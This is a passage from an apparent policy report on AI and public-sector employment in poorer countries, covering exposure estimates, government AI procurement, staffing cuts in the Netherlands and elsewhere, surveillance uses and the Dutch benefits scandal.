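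The government carried out the transfer but largely neglected the AI. A division head became a senior specialist and a section head a junior one, often an archivist, planner or procurement officer. By January 2020 the reform ministry had converted 141 of its own management posts and kept three, according to Setkab's *Gov’t Seeks to Complete Structural Job Transfer this Year* (2020). Managers who controlled budgets or signed official approvals were exempt. A 2022 regulation guaranteed that nobody's income would fall. Kementerian PANRB's *SE Menteri PAN RB Nomor 21 Tahun 2022* (2022), a circular explaining the rule, gives the example of a head of household supplies who becomes a procurement specialist but hasn't earned the required certificate. The ministry moves him to another specialist title, and he keeps a division head's pay.

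Much of the old hierarchy survived under the new names. According to a paper from ACCSM+3, a symposium of Asian civil services, converted officials had to act as "coordinators" and "sub-coordinators", doing their former supervisory work on top of their new duties. Their retirement age also rose, so the reform may have kept some on the payroll for longer. Some managers were not converted at all. Management posts fell from 10.8% of permanent civil servants in June 2019 to about 8% in December 2022, as it appears from a chart by Kementerian PANRB (2023). Converting both ranks completely would have left under 1%.

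Kompas' *Bureaucratic reform cannot be delayed again* (2019) reports that a member of parliament had warned of unrest because so many officials were involved. No large protests by officials followed, as one would expect when they keep their pay. *Government to downsize bureaucracy staffers* (Susilo, 2023) reports that in January 2023 the reform minister said digital services should cut the need for administrative staff by about 30% in five years, with retraining and no forced early retirement. He added that people would no longer see the bureaucracy as a place to absorb the unemployed. The article also quotes a public policy lecturer who complained that the reform had done little more than change names.

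### Staying, moving and retiring

Computerisation has usually ended in one of three ways, and a single government can produce all of them. Most often, the employer installs the system and keeps its staff. Nigeria removed names from its payroll without cutting actual workers, and Indian banks kept their clerks while business grew. Digital services also need people to help those who can't use them. *The Missing Link* (2025), a study of these helpers, argues that many people are on the margins of digital life and reach online government only through someone else.

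Staff may also move to other work, as the Indonesian managers did on paper, but actually changing jobs is harder because it depends on what people can learn. *Penyederhanaan Birokrasi Melalui Penyetaraan Jabatan Administrasi ke dalam Jabatan Fungsional* (Supardy, Pujasakti and Wicaksono, 2023) cites a 2017 assessment of 2,670 division heads in local government, of whom only 7% showed both high competence and high potential. The assessment tested them as managers, so it may be a poor guide to how well they would do as archivists. But it is a reason not to assume that a government can retrain its surplus administrators as tax inspectors.

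Posts can also disappear when people leave and are not replaced. This is slow and hard to trace to a computer, because people retire years after it is installed and some other reform has usually happened in between. It may be the most common way computers have reduced state employment, and it is the hardest to see in payroll statistics. Governments rarely dismiss staff, and some that paid people to leave later rehired them.

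### What AI could change

Earlier systems needed people to type in data. In Bihar, officials had to enter workers' names twice, and the state sent data-entry operators to help them. The table uses an invented permit office to show why that mattered for jobs, giving the minutes of staff time each application takes.

| Task | Paper only | With a database | With a database and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
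| Read the form and record it | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| Look up earlier records | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to the applicant | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 21 | 11 |

The database saves nine minutes per application, so the office needs as many clerks as before if the number of applications grows by about two-fifths. AI that reads the form leaves a clerk only two minutes of checking, so the office would need nearly three times its original number of applications to keep everyone busy. Growth in demand masked the effect of earlier computers on staffing, but it is less likely to mask the effect of AI.

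However, earlier technology also removed some of the clerks' typing. Tajik firms that filed their taxes online entered the figures themselves. That works for a firm with an accountant, but much less well for a farmer who can't read the form. AI that listens to a spoken request could serve the farmer directly, which would threaten the jobs of go-betweens as well as clerks.

Computerising a land registry used to mean hiring people to copy out the ledgers, which added clerical work in the early years. If software can read the ledgers, governments in the poorest countries might skip that stage and go from paper to smaller offices within a few years. They would still need electricity, a working network and people to maintain the software. The World Bank's index recorded setbacks even in ordinary payroll and personnel systems, mostly in fragile states.

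The politics of these cases had little to do with how good the software was. Nigerian lecturers, Indian bank clerks and Indonesian managers all kept something they were about to lose to a computer or a president's decision, and unions and ministers could protect workers this way again. But keeping its section heads in 2019 cost Indonesia's government little, because no software could have done their work. Once software can do that work, the government gives up a saving on every post it keeps.

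## How much administrative work AI could do

The amount a government could save by automating a clerk's post depends on how much of the work software can do. Economists estimate this for whole countries with exposure scores, which rate the tasks in each occupation by how well AI could perform them. Using these scores to estimate how many posts could be automated requires several more assumptions, most of which matter more in poor countries than in rich ones.

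### From a list of tasks to a national figure

*Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) gives the broadest recent estimates, covering 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's workers. Gmyrek works for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, and the other two work for the World Bank. Their calculation has three steps.

1. Score each task from 0 to 1 by how far generative AI, the kind that writes text and answers questions, could automate it. The scores come from an index that the ILO and a Polish research institute published in 2025. It covers nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and combines a survey of 1,640 workers, experts' judgements and an AI model's ratings.
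2. Average the scores within each occupation, and measure how much they vary from task to task.
3. Use labour surveys to count the people in each occupation, and divide the number in exposed occupations by the total.

An invented ministry with 400 staff shows what comes out.

| Occupation | Staff | Scores for four tasks | Average | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerk | 100 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 | Low |
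| Office manager | 50 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.45 | High |
| Guard | 250 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | None |

AI could do much of each of the clerk's tasks, so the clerk's job counts as highly exposed in the index and a candidate for automation. The manager's job counts as moderately exposed because AI could take over some of its tasks but others need a person, so AI would more likely assist the manager than replace them. In this ministry, 25% of jobs are highly exposed and 12.5% are moderately exposed. Many headlines add the two figures together, which here would give "AI affects 37.5% of jobs".

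Even in the highly exposed group, AI could replace some work and assist with other work. Another widely used measure counts a task as exposed if a language model could do it in less than half the time. The score doesn't show whether an office would use the saved time to cut clerks or to handle more files. Gmyrek and colleagues cite evidence that employers' demand for workers fell where average exposure was high and rose where exposure varied a lot between tasks. This supports the way the index separates the two groups, but the data come from an online platform and cover the US labour market, where employers can dismiss people much more easily than a ministry can.

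The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares six such measures and finds that they mostly agree on which occupations AI affects. Researchers build most of them in a similar way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems. The Bank also warns that exposure is not the same as use, that the task lists are static, and that the scores involve some subjective judgement.

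### Few exposed jobs, many of them in government

The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could assist people in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries. The automation figure is low there because most people farm, trade or do manual work.

Gmyrek and colleagues had detailed occupational data for only 50 countries. For many others, they used scores from a similar country, matched on occupations, income, internet use, region and population. The averages for groups of countries are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one country.

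Graduates in low-income countries are much more exposed to AI than other workers there. About 32.5% of them have jobs with some exposure, not far below the 37.7% of graduates in high-income countries. Some 13.2% hold jobs that AI might automate, and 72% of those already have internet access, so poor infrastructure won't protect them for long. Graduates are the people who traditionally wanted state jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which the office jobs that brought many women into paid work in rich countries never appear in poor ones.

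The World Bank used the same data to compare public administration with the rest of the economy. The table gives the percentage of jobs in each group.

| Countries | Public administration, highly exposed | Public administration, moderately exposed | Other sectors, highly exposed | Other sectors, moderately exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and lower-middle income | 25.7 | About 13 | 2.6 | About 13 |
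| Upper-middle income | 23.3 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| High income | 19.6 | 19.9 | 13.3 | 17.9 |

In the poorest group of countries, jobs in public administration are about ten times as likely to be highly exposed as other jobs. At that ratio, if public administration employed 3% of a country's workers, it would account for nearly a quarter of the highly exposed jobs. In rich countries, public administration jobs are only one and a half times as likely to be highly exposed, because banks, insurers and other firms employ many office workers too.

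The 25.7% figure probably understates exposure in government offices because the study uses a broad definition of public administration that includes soldiers and police officers. If they made up 40% of the sector and none of their jobs were highly exposed, about 43% of the remaining jobs would be.

When Gmyrek and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, age and education, public administration ranked third for exposure to automation, behind finance and business services and slightly behind transport and communications. Part of its high exposure therefore comes from employing educated people in towns. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in LAC* also lists public administration among the formal sectors in Latin America and the Caribbean where workers are more exposed.

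Outsiders can't easily check the comparison between sectors because Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026) aren't allowed to redistribute the country files behind it, according to their *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*.

### The same title, different work

Exposure scores based on Polish tasks are accurate for Ghana only if a clerk in Accra does the same work as a clerk in Warsaw. Gmyrek and colleagues tested this with skills surveys from 46 countries that asked people what they did at work. Within the same occupations, workers in poorer countries did far less non-routine analytical work, such as reading reports or spending half an hour on a hard problem. They also used computers less and did more physical work. In the most exposed group of occupations, which includes many clerical jobs, computer use dipped and manual work rose, probably because clerks spend part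 of the day handling paper.

The researchers then recalculated each country's average exposure from the tasks people reported. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that standard scores overstate AI's effect in poorer countries. They did not reclassify individual occupations, so there is no corrected version of the 25.7% figure for public administration.

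The correction relies on weak data. Many people surveyed in the poorer countries skipped questions, and on average 38% did not answer those about reading. The researchers therefore predicted the other tasks from answers about computer use, which nearly everyone gave. Those answers came from surveys done between 2012 and about 2016, and many ministries have bought computers since, so the correction probably makes today's offices look less exposed than they are.

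Some manual tasks need a person, while others exist only because the records are on paper. Fetching a file from a cabinet is scored as manual work, but the task disappears once the files are scanned. Low exposure in a paper-based registry therefore doesn't mean that the clerk's work is safe, because automation may only be waiting for the scanning.

### An AI model rates Brazil's federal posts

Studies of particular civil services could avoid some of these problems by starting from officials' actual duties. Lima, Passos and de Souza (2025) tried this with Brazil's ministry of management in *Analysis of automation and retraining opportunities for the Brazilian federal public service*. They selected 142 intermediate-level posts from the career plan for technical and administrative staff in federal education, some of which also exist in other agencies.

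The official list of duties dated from 1987. The researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to drop obsolete duties and to add or remove others until every post had eight, which gave 1,136 in all. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, then rated how far technology could automate each duty and how soon. The technologies included robots, sensors and 3D printing as well as AI. The score for a post was the average over its eight duties of

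(frequency × importance × level of automation × time horizon) / 400

Frequency and importance run from 1 to 5, automation from 0 (none) to 4 (total), and the horizon from 1 (more than five years away) to 4 (possible now). A weekly duty (4) of high importance (4) that technology could half automate (2) within two years (3) scores 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 / 400, or 0.24.

The model estimated that technology could affect 72% of the duties immediately or within two years. That figure includes duties that technology could automate only slightly. Only 301 of the 1,136 duties, about 26%, received a high or total automation rating. No post scored above 0.52 out of 1, and the most common scores were between 0.24 and 0.28.

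These low scores understate how much of the work software could do, because the formula multiplies that amount by how often each duty comes up. A post made up entirely of weekly duties of high importance would score only 0.64 even if software could do all of them today. A post at 0.52 may therefore be fairly close to full automation.

A more basic weakness is that GPT-4 wrote about two-thirds of the duties itself, so the study largely shows one AI model's estimates of what another could do to jobs as the first model described them. The team and officials reviewed the results, but nobody asked the people in the posts what their work involved. The results also count posts rather than people, so a post with three holders has the same weight as one with 3,000. The career plan includes drivers and theatre props specialists, whose jobs have little to do with administration.

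Lima and colleagues summarise earlier Brazilian studies, which estimated automation risk by counting words in job descriptions. A 2021 study estimated that 20% of about 520,000 federal employees worked in occupations highly susceptible to automation within a decade. A 2022 study put 5.5% of almost 100,000 Federal District employees at high risk. Both found more risk in jobs that needed less education, whereas more recent work on generative AI finds exposure at every pay level, often with more in better-paid jobs. A third study, of formal jobs across the economy, found that administrative roles kept growing despite their high potential for automation.

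The study is part of a wider effort to help the Brazilian ministry decide which careers to merge or abolish and how many people to recruit through future entrance examinations. The model's scores could therefore reduce the number of vacancies long before any software does the work.

### What happens when people use it

Trials that randomly give some workers an AI assistant measure how much time it saves. Most of the trials the World Bank lists involved private-sector white-collar workers. In one, office staff at 66 large firms spent 12% less time on email when given Microsoft's Copilot. In another, ChatGPT cut the time for simple writing tasks by 40%. Customer service agents with an AI assistant were 15% more productive.

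Time saved on one task is a smaller share of the whole job. Suppose a clerk spends two hours of an eight-hour day on email. Saving 12% of that frees about 14 minutes, or 3% of the day, so an office of 100 such clerks would save the equivalent of three clerks' time. If the clerks instead spent those two hours writing and AI saved 40%, the office would save the equivalent of ten clerks' time. Both figures are well below what a label like "highly exposed" suggests. However, these trials tested assistants that respond only when a person asks, and several used models that are now years old.

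The World Bank reports that various studies found generative AI improved the quality and speed of public employees' work in high-income countries. It also cites an estimate for the British central government, whose staff deal with the public about a billion times a year. Saving one minute on each transaction that AI could automate would save about 1,200 person-years of work. That would be a worthwhile gain, but it has been calculated rather than measured.

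The Bank's trials from poorer countries come mostly from clinics and schools, so they are indirect evidence about office work. In Kenya, an assistant that alerted clinicians to possible mistakes improved their record-keeping and adherence to guidelines but had no significant effect on patients' health. In Nigeria, health workers liked a language model's feedback but were poor at telling its good advice from its bad. Clerks in a benefits office could have the same difficulty. They would pass on errors if they accepted every answer, and would save little time if they checked them all. In Brazil, software that graded essays gave teachers more time to discuss writing with their pupils, whose marks in an important examination improved. A government short of staff would hope to free up time in the same way.

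None of these results shows that a ministry would need fewer people. A clerk who finishes 14 minutes earlier each day can use the time to take more applications or take longer breaks. To cut posts, a manager has to combine many small savings, usually by giving two people's remaining tasks to one of them.

### Scores that lag behind the software

Exposure scores quickly become outdated. In its first estimates, in 2023, the ILO found that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income countries were at risk of automation. By 2026 the figures were 14.2% and somewhat under 3%. Part of the increase comes from changes to the ILO's task list and its way of grouping occupations, but the models also improved a great deal in those three years.

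The scores also rate each task separately, as if a person were asking a chatbot for help with it. AI agents can now complete long series of tasks on their own. A benefit claim, for example, might need five steps: reading the form, checking the identity record, calculating the payment, writing to the claimant and updating the register. A chatbot can help with each step, but the clerk has to start every one and carry the result to the next. An agent with access to the records can do that too. The scores leave out the time this saves, which may be most of the working day in an office that handles many small files.

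Reliability matters more when software carries out the steps in sequence. If it gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it handles 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of claims without error. Out of 1,000 claims, 96 contain a mistake that somebody has to find. A small improvement, to 99.5% per step, reduces that to 25, a cut of almost three-quarters, and the staff needed to correct faulty claims might fall about as fast. Task scores would not show this improvement until someone rated the tasks again.

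Published scores of how much administrative work AI could do are probably too low for a ministry with good digital records. They are probably too high, for now, for a ministry that still keeps paper ledgers, because an AI agent can't look up a birth certificate that exists only on paper. The law may also require an official to sign each decision, which keeps a person in the process even if software does everything else.

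### A country of 50 million people

The first column of figures shows what such estimates could mean for jobs in a hypothetical country of 50 million people with 23 state employees per 1,000 inhabitants, the average for low-income countries. A fifth of these employees are core administrators. The calculation assumes that AI could do enough of their work for the government to cut a quarter of their posts, and that it does so only through attrition, with 3% of administrators leaving each year. The second column repeats the calculation for a country with a much larger payroll.

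| | 23 employees per 1,000 people | 80 employees per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| State employees | 1,150,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Administrators | 230,000 | 800,000 |
| Posts that could go | 57,500 | 200,000 |
| Departures a year | 6,900 | 24,000 |
| Years needed | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The cut would take the same time in both countries because every quantity is proportional to the payroll. If 3% of the remaining workforce leaves each year, it takes nearly nine and a half years. That rate roughly matches Romania's expected retirements. Many poorer countries have younger officials, and at 2% a year the cut would take more than 12 years.

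The assumption that a quarter of posts could go is close to the 25.7% of public administration jobs that the World Bank rates as highly exposed to AI, but that doesn't confirm it. If AI saved only half the working time in those jobs, and none elsewhere, the smaller country could do without about 29,000 posts. If agents also took over a large part of the moderately exposed jobs, the number could be well over 57,500. *The public sector in the age of Gen AI*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, uses the ILO method to estimate that AI could automate 7.45% of public sector jobs worldwide. Applied to all 1.15 million state employees, that would be about 86,000 posts, a higher figure partly because it includes clerks in schools and hospitals. The 7.45% is a world average, though, and may not suit a country where teachers and nurses make up more of the payroll.

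The calculation also assumes that the government can move staff between jobs. The person who retires may be the only engineer who understands the water permits, while the clerks whose work the software now does may be decades from retirement. If the government left empty only the posts that software could fill, about 1,700 would become vacant each year in the smaller country, and the change would take a generation. To reach 57,500 in eight years, the government would have to freeze all administrative hiring and train surplus clerks to do the work of those who leave.

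The loss that matters to people hoping for a state job is the 6,900 fewer openings each year, or 24,000 in the larger state. Tamil Nadu, which had about 62 million people, began a hiring freeze in 2001 that removed roughly 1,800 vacancies a year in the affected services. The imaginary country with the smaller state would lose almost four times as many openings, and the one with the larger state 13 times as many. Tamil Nadu produced about 97,000 male graduates a year at the time, equivalent to about 78,000 in a country of 50 million. The lost openings would equal one for every 11 of those men in the smaller state, and almost one for every three in the larger. Counting women would lower both ratios, as would the growth in universities since then, but more graduates would also mean more competition for the remaining posts.

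## AI in government offices so far

Purchasing records and accounts of working systems give a better idea of what AI does in ministries now than exposure scores, which estimate what it could do. Most of the AI that governments have bought does non-clerical work, and the firmest plans to cut positions come from rich countries.

### What governments have bought

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 has the broadest count of government AI contracts. Its team used the AI model GPT-5 to classify 6.1 million public contracts from the European Union, the Bank and the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes the publication of government contracts. About 15,800 of them, or one in 390, were for AI. The table divides these into internal systems and those that serve the public or large numbers of staff.

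| Countries | Internal systems | Systems for the public or frontline staff | Total | Share of all AI contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 338 | 36 | 374 | 2% |
| Lower-middle income | 1,302 | 149 | 1,451 | 9% |
| Upper-middle income | 1,190 | 146 | 1,336 | 8% |
| High income | 11,156 | 1,443 | 12,599 | 80% |

The 19 low-income countries with any internal systems bought about 18 each, compared with 279 each in the 40 high-income countries. Some of this gap reflects differences in what governments publish. European governments list their larger contracts in one database, while the count leaves out ministries that publish nothing or build their own software, and officials who draft letters with free chatbots. It also gives a small pilot the same weight as a national tax system.

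Internal systems make up 88.7% of the total, but the Bank sorts systems mainly by how many people operate them, so this share does not measure how much office work governments have automated. An internal, or "back-end", system is run by a few specialists using central data. Examples include a flood forecast and a program that picks tax returns to audit. An AI assistant for 10,000 clerks would fall into the other group because it has so many users.

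Most of the systems (78.5%) were predictive or optimising. Predictive AI uses past data to estimate things such as which insurance claims are likely to be false, and optimising AI looks for the best way to allocate resources, such as vehicles to routes. Only 7.6% were generative, the kind of AI on which the exposure scores are based. In poorer countries the most common internal uses were decision support, satellite image analysis and early warning of hazards. Speech and document processing, the use closest to a clerk's work, ranked well below these, behind farming, energy and surveillance. Generative AI's share is probably higher among the newest contracts, because ministries could buy very little of it before 2023.

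### What happened to the staff

South Africa's automatic tax assessment is one of the largest working systems in a middle-income country. It completed 5.8 million assessments in 2025 and paid out more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. The revenue service already receives data from employers, banks and medical insurers, so it can work out the tax itself and ask the taxpayer to check the result. Much of this work is matching records, which doesn't need advanced AI.

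The World Bank measures South Africa's tax assessment system by assessments and refunds, not by its effect on staffing. If an official had spent ten minutes on each assessment, the work would have occupied about 580 people for a year. The system probably saved much less staff time than that, because many South Africans already filed online and computers did the calculations. Like online filing in Tajikistan, it may mostly save taxpayers' time. Singapore's tax authority estimates that its chatbot, which can answer questions and change payment plans, saved taxpayers 11,666 hours in 2024, about seven years of one person's work.

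Kenya's courts use an algorithm to help choose mediators, who help people settle disputes without a trial. Court officers used to telephone mediators and keep records in spreadsheets, and finding a mediator could take ten days. The software now suggests one instantly, based on accreditation, availability and past results, and officers make the final decision. The courts assign most cases within a day. The system handles over 10,000 cases a year, so even if each assignment once took an hour of phone calls, the saving would equal about six full-time jobs nationwide. One court assistant told the Bank that staff were still explaining the system to mediators.

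In India, a chatbot answers farmers' questions about a national income support scheme in 11 languages. It handled about 2.7 million queries in its first 186 days with more advanced AI, nearly seven times as many as officials could have. On that estimate, some 2.3 million questions would otherwise have gone unanswered, so the chatbot mostly did work that nobody was doing, as one would expect in a state with too few staff. It also removed a reason to hire more people, because answering every farmer without it would have taken almost seven times as many staff.

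A trial in Bangladesh tested whether software could replace visits by survey staff. The government wanted to give cash to the poorest 21% of households in the trial areas. The usual method sends someone to every home to record what the family owns. The alternative took much less labour. It predicted poverty from mobile phone records, using a model that researchers had trained on a survey of 5,000 households. The visits identified 52% of the poor households and the phone model 32%, while choosing at random would have found 21%. Some poor families had no phone or kept changing their number.

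The Bank's accounts of these four systems mention no lost posts, though the Bank did not set out to look for any. Some systems need more staff to be useful, because software that finds bogus companies or illegal logging has little effect without enough inspectors to act on what it finds.

### Cuts in the Netherlands and New Zealand

The largest plan that links AI to a smaller workforce is in the Netherlands, where the government said on 26 October 2026 that it would cut an estimated 25,000 full-time jobs in central government. Stan (2026) reports in *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* that the savings should be €900 million in 2027 and rise to €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Police and defence are among the exempt areas, while some departments in ministries, inspectorates and agencies could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff.

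AI is only one part of this plan, and the cabinet won't set its goals for AI until the first quarter of 2027. The cabinet also wants to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, close advisory committees, sell buildings and have two employees share each desk. The savings come to €140,000 for each lost job, which is more than most officials cost, so some of the money probably comes from these other measures. Parliament has passed non-binding motions asking the government to use AI to raise its productivity by 20%, but nobody has shown how many of the 25,000 jobs AI could do.

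Central government had a record 160,000 staff at the end of 2025, 41% more than in 2018, although earlier cabinets had promised to reduce the number. If the whole cut happens, 135,000 will remain, still about 19% more than in 2018. If it takes until 2035, it will remove about 2,800 posts a year, or under 2% of staff. The government could manage much of that by not replacing people who retire, though probably not in departments that must lose half their staff.

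The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) quotes ING's chief economist, Marieke Blom, who doubts that the government will meet its targets, since hiring picked up after earlier cuts. She also expects AI to create work. Citizens now use chatbots to write complaints and legal claims, and researchers led by Chris Schmitz documented 84 cases of resulting surges in 11 countries. Ministries might then need AI to handle the extra letters. This is less of a worry for now in countries where few people write to the state, but a free chatbot that drafts appeals could be very useful there to someone who has lost a benefit and can't afford a lawyer.

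New Zealand went further in law in late May 2026, when its parliament passed a bill that opens the way to automated decisions on welfare benefits. The country's largest trade union, PSA (2026), accuses the government of sacking 8,700 public servants and hoping that AI will fill the gap. The figure is the union's own, and the union has an interest in stressing the cuts. It calls AI an "excuse", which suggests it thinks the government would be cutting jobs anyway. It also says that ministries are cutting the IT teams they would need to install the software.

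The French government tested an AI assistant for ten months and found that it cut the time spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarising by 16%. In June 2026 it began giving the assistant to all public employees, but said it would not accept an AI that replaces civil servants. The Netherlands has taken the opposite approach with access to much the same technology, so the difference is a political choice.

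### Plans in poorer countries and the Gulf

There is no known measured case in which a low- or middle-income government cut jobs or reduced hiring because AI was doing the work. Small cuts may have gone unreported.

Fiji, a middle-income country, has come closest to announcing such a plan. Prime Minister Sitiveni Rabuka told parliament in July 2026 that the civil service could shrink as technology and AI took over some of its functions, according to Fiji Sun's *Rabuka signals civil service 'right-sizing'*. A review may recommend reductions, but Rabuka gave no number or date, and the finance minister said the government was still working on an AI policy. Indonesia's 2019 order to replace managers with AI sounded much firmer, but most of the managers it affected just got new titles.

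The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious target: moving 50% of government operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years (ANI, 2026, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*). This does not necessarily mean cutting half of all posts, and the government has given no figure for posts. It is also training more than 80,000 employees to use such agents (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*), which suggests it does not plan to dismiss most of them soon. Al Naqbi (2026), in *We need AI to make government more human, not less*, argues that Abu Dhabi's programme will free employees for more complex work.

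These assurances may well be sincere, but even if the UAE did cut jobs, it would be a poor guide for other countries. Citizens are a small minority of its population, and the state employs many foreigners, whose contracts it could let lapse while leaving citizens' jobs alone. Jordan does not have that option, because fewer than 1% of its working foreigners have a public job.

Hiring freezes are a more common way to shrink a payroll, and governments usually impose them to save money. *Govt freezes non-critical hiring* (Tlhage, 2026) reports that Namibia froze recruitment for non-critical posts in October 2026 because of weak growth and pressure on its budget. Suppose a government in this position uses AI to cope with the work and, when its finances recover, finds it can do without half of the vacant posts. Those lost jobs would be recorded as budget cuts, although AI had made the losses permanent.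 To detect this, researchers would need to know which vacancies each office left empty, when it started using AI, and what happened in similar offices without it.

### US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024

The nearest thing to a measurement of AI's effect on government staffing comes from the United States. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, used federal employment records for 23 quarters from 2019 to 2024. They gave each agency a score:

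agency's exposure = sum over all occupations of (occupation's share of staff × occupation's exposure score)

When an agency's exposure rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation of the quarterly changes), the share of its staff in routine jobs (administrative, clerical and manual) fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the share in expert jobs (professional and technical) rose by 1.5 points. The median salary also moved closer to the average. Pieroni and Rossello Roig take this as a sign that agencies with many exposed jobs change their mix of staff instead of cutting staff, partly because civil service rules make dismissal hard.

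However, the study doesn't measure whether any agency used AI. Each occupation's score is fixed, so an agency's exposure can rise only if its mix of staff changes. Suppose an agency has 60 routine staff, whose jobs score 0.5 on average, and 40 experts, whose jobs score 0.9. Its exposure is 0.66. If ten experts replace ten routine staff, exposure rises to 0.70 and the routine share falls by ten points. This would happen even if the agency used no AI.

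Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge this and claim no causal effect. They argue that the result isn't purely mechanical, because the job categories and the exposure scores come from separate sources. Still, much of the pattern could arise because expert jobs tend to score higher than the routine category as a whole, which includes manual work. The safest conclusion is that some federal agencies were replacing routine staff with experts in those years, as governments have done for decades and for many reasons. The study ends in 2024, so it also provides little evidence about what AI agents will do.

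Civil service rules proved weaker than the study's model assumes. According to Bloomberg calculations published in The Straits Times, about 300,000 US federal employees left their jobs in 2025 after the Trump administration set out to shrink the workforce. Politicians made that decision largely without relying on evidence that software could do the work.

### Facial recognition after unrest

The evidence that AI helps rulers control their citizens is stronger than the evidence that it replaces officials. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied police use of facial recognition in China by combining records of government contracts with data on unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then developed more products for both the state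 and private customers, and were more likely to export.

A local government that buys cameras after a protest probably also sends more police and makes more arrests, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the cameras contributed. But the study follows the same places over time, and the purchases came after the unrest, as one would expect if officials saw the technology as a tool of control.

At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019, according to an index from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import such technology, especially after political unrest. Governments can also turn systems built for other purposes on their citizens. Israel, for example, used phone tracking developed for counterterrorism to trace people exposed to COVID-19.

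Rulers can use surveillance instead of state jobs to prevent revolt. In Ali and Elbadawi's model, cameras that cut a revolt's chance of success by a third would also cut the number of posts the ruler needs by a third. A government could therefore lose interest in providing jobs before it had software that could do the clerks' work. Surveillance and automation also reinforce each other, since a ruler who expects dismissed clerks to protest can buy cameras before the dismissals.

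The Chinese study doesn't show that facial recognition replaced jobs in this way. Wen found that state firms in Xinjiang hired more minority men when the threat of conflict rose, so China's government has used both jobs and surveillance, although it later relied much more on surveillance there. Facial recognition also works on public gatherings, but it is much less useful against officials who deliberately work slowly, the usual form of resistance in Bihar and Andhra Pradesh.

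Citizens can also use AI to monitor the government. In Ukraine, the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International runs a project that uses machine learning to find suspicious government contracts and passes complaints to regulators and the police. It has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017. Such monitoring requires a government that publishes its contracts and tolerates scrutiny of them, which many of the countries in this report lack.

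### How an automated system helped bring down a Dutch cabinet

An automated system can also endanger the government that uses it. Between 2015 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority used software to detect welfare fraud, mainly in childcare benefits. The system wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, disproportionately from migrant backgrounds. Many had to repay large sums, and some lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced. A parliamentary inquiry blamed bias and the system's lack of transparency, and in January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned.

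The software was only part of the cause. Officials applied the law in a way that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit because of a small error, and officials carried out the checks and sent the demands. In 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers warned that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors didn't act. This weakens the argument that officials protect citizens from a bad system, since most of those involved went along with it and the one who objected had no effect. Outside pressure from parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament finally stopped the practice.

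The system also created a lot of administrative work. The state had to set up a new organisation to examine parents' claims and pay compensation, and that work was still going on years later. Any estimate of how many jobs automating welfare decisions could cut, including in New Zealand, should allow for some mistakes on this scale.

The scandal brought down the government, but it is a weak example of destabilisation. An election was already due two months later. Rutte's party won it, and he stayed in office until 2024. The regime was not in danger. The people harmed were claimants, and dismissed officials played no part.

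Errors in benefit decisions are a different risk from job losses, and they could matter more in a poor country, where a wrongly stopped payment may be a family's only income. Yet they are less likely to bring down a government there. The World Bank warns that where institutions are weak, errors take longer to be discovered and people have fewer ways to challenge them. Jharkhand's state government did not resign, although its identity checks cut off at least 1.5 million legitimate claimants at some point, over 50 times as many people as the Dutch system wrongly flagged.

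## Can cash, severance or guaranteed work replace a state job?

A government that automates clerks' work could offer people substitutes for the lost jobs, such as insurance, cash, severance or guaranteed work. Households need a substitute that protects their income, and rulers also want one that keeps people quiet and sometimes loyal. Researchers have tested many of these arrangements in poorer countries, but almost never on officials.

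### How little cover exists outside formal jobs

In most low- and middle-income countries, pensions, health cover and paid leave are tied to a formal job, so people who lose the job lose these too. The World Bank reports that in many of these countries 60 to 80% of workers have no formal social insurance. A former clerk who starts trading or driving a taxi would usually have none either.

Other kinds of help are also limited. The World Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* (2025) reports that 1.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection, and another 400 million receive benefits too small to do much good. In low-income countries, social protection reaches only one person in four. That figure includes pensioners and poor families who receive cash, so the share of people who could claim benefits for losing a job must be smaller.

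Cash transfers in low-income countries add an average of 11% to what poor people already live on. If a poor household lives on a fifth of a clerk's salary, the transfer is worth about 2% of that salary.

A former clerk might not qualify for cash aid. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues explain in *Social Protection in the Developing World* (2024) that governments in poorer countries can't observe informal earnings, so many judge who is poor by visible signs such as a household's location and possessions. They update this information only every few years. A clerk who lost a post would still own the motorbike and refrigerator bought with the salary, and could be classed as well off long after the savings ran out.

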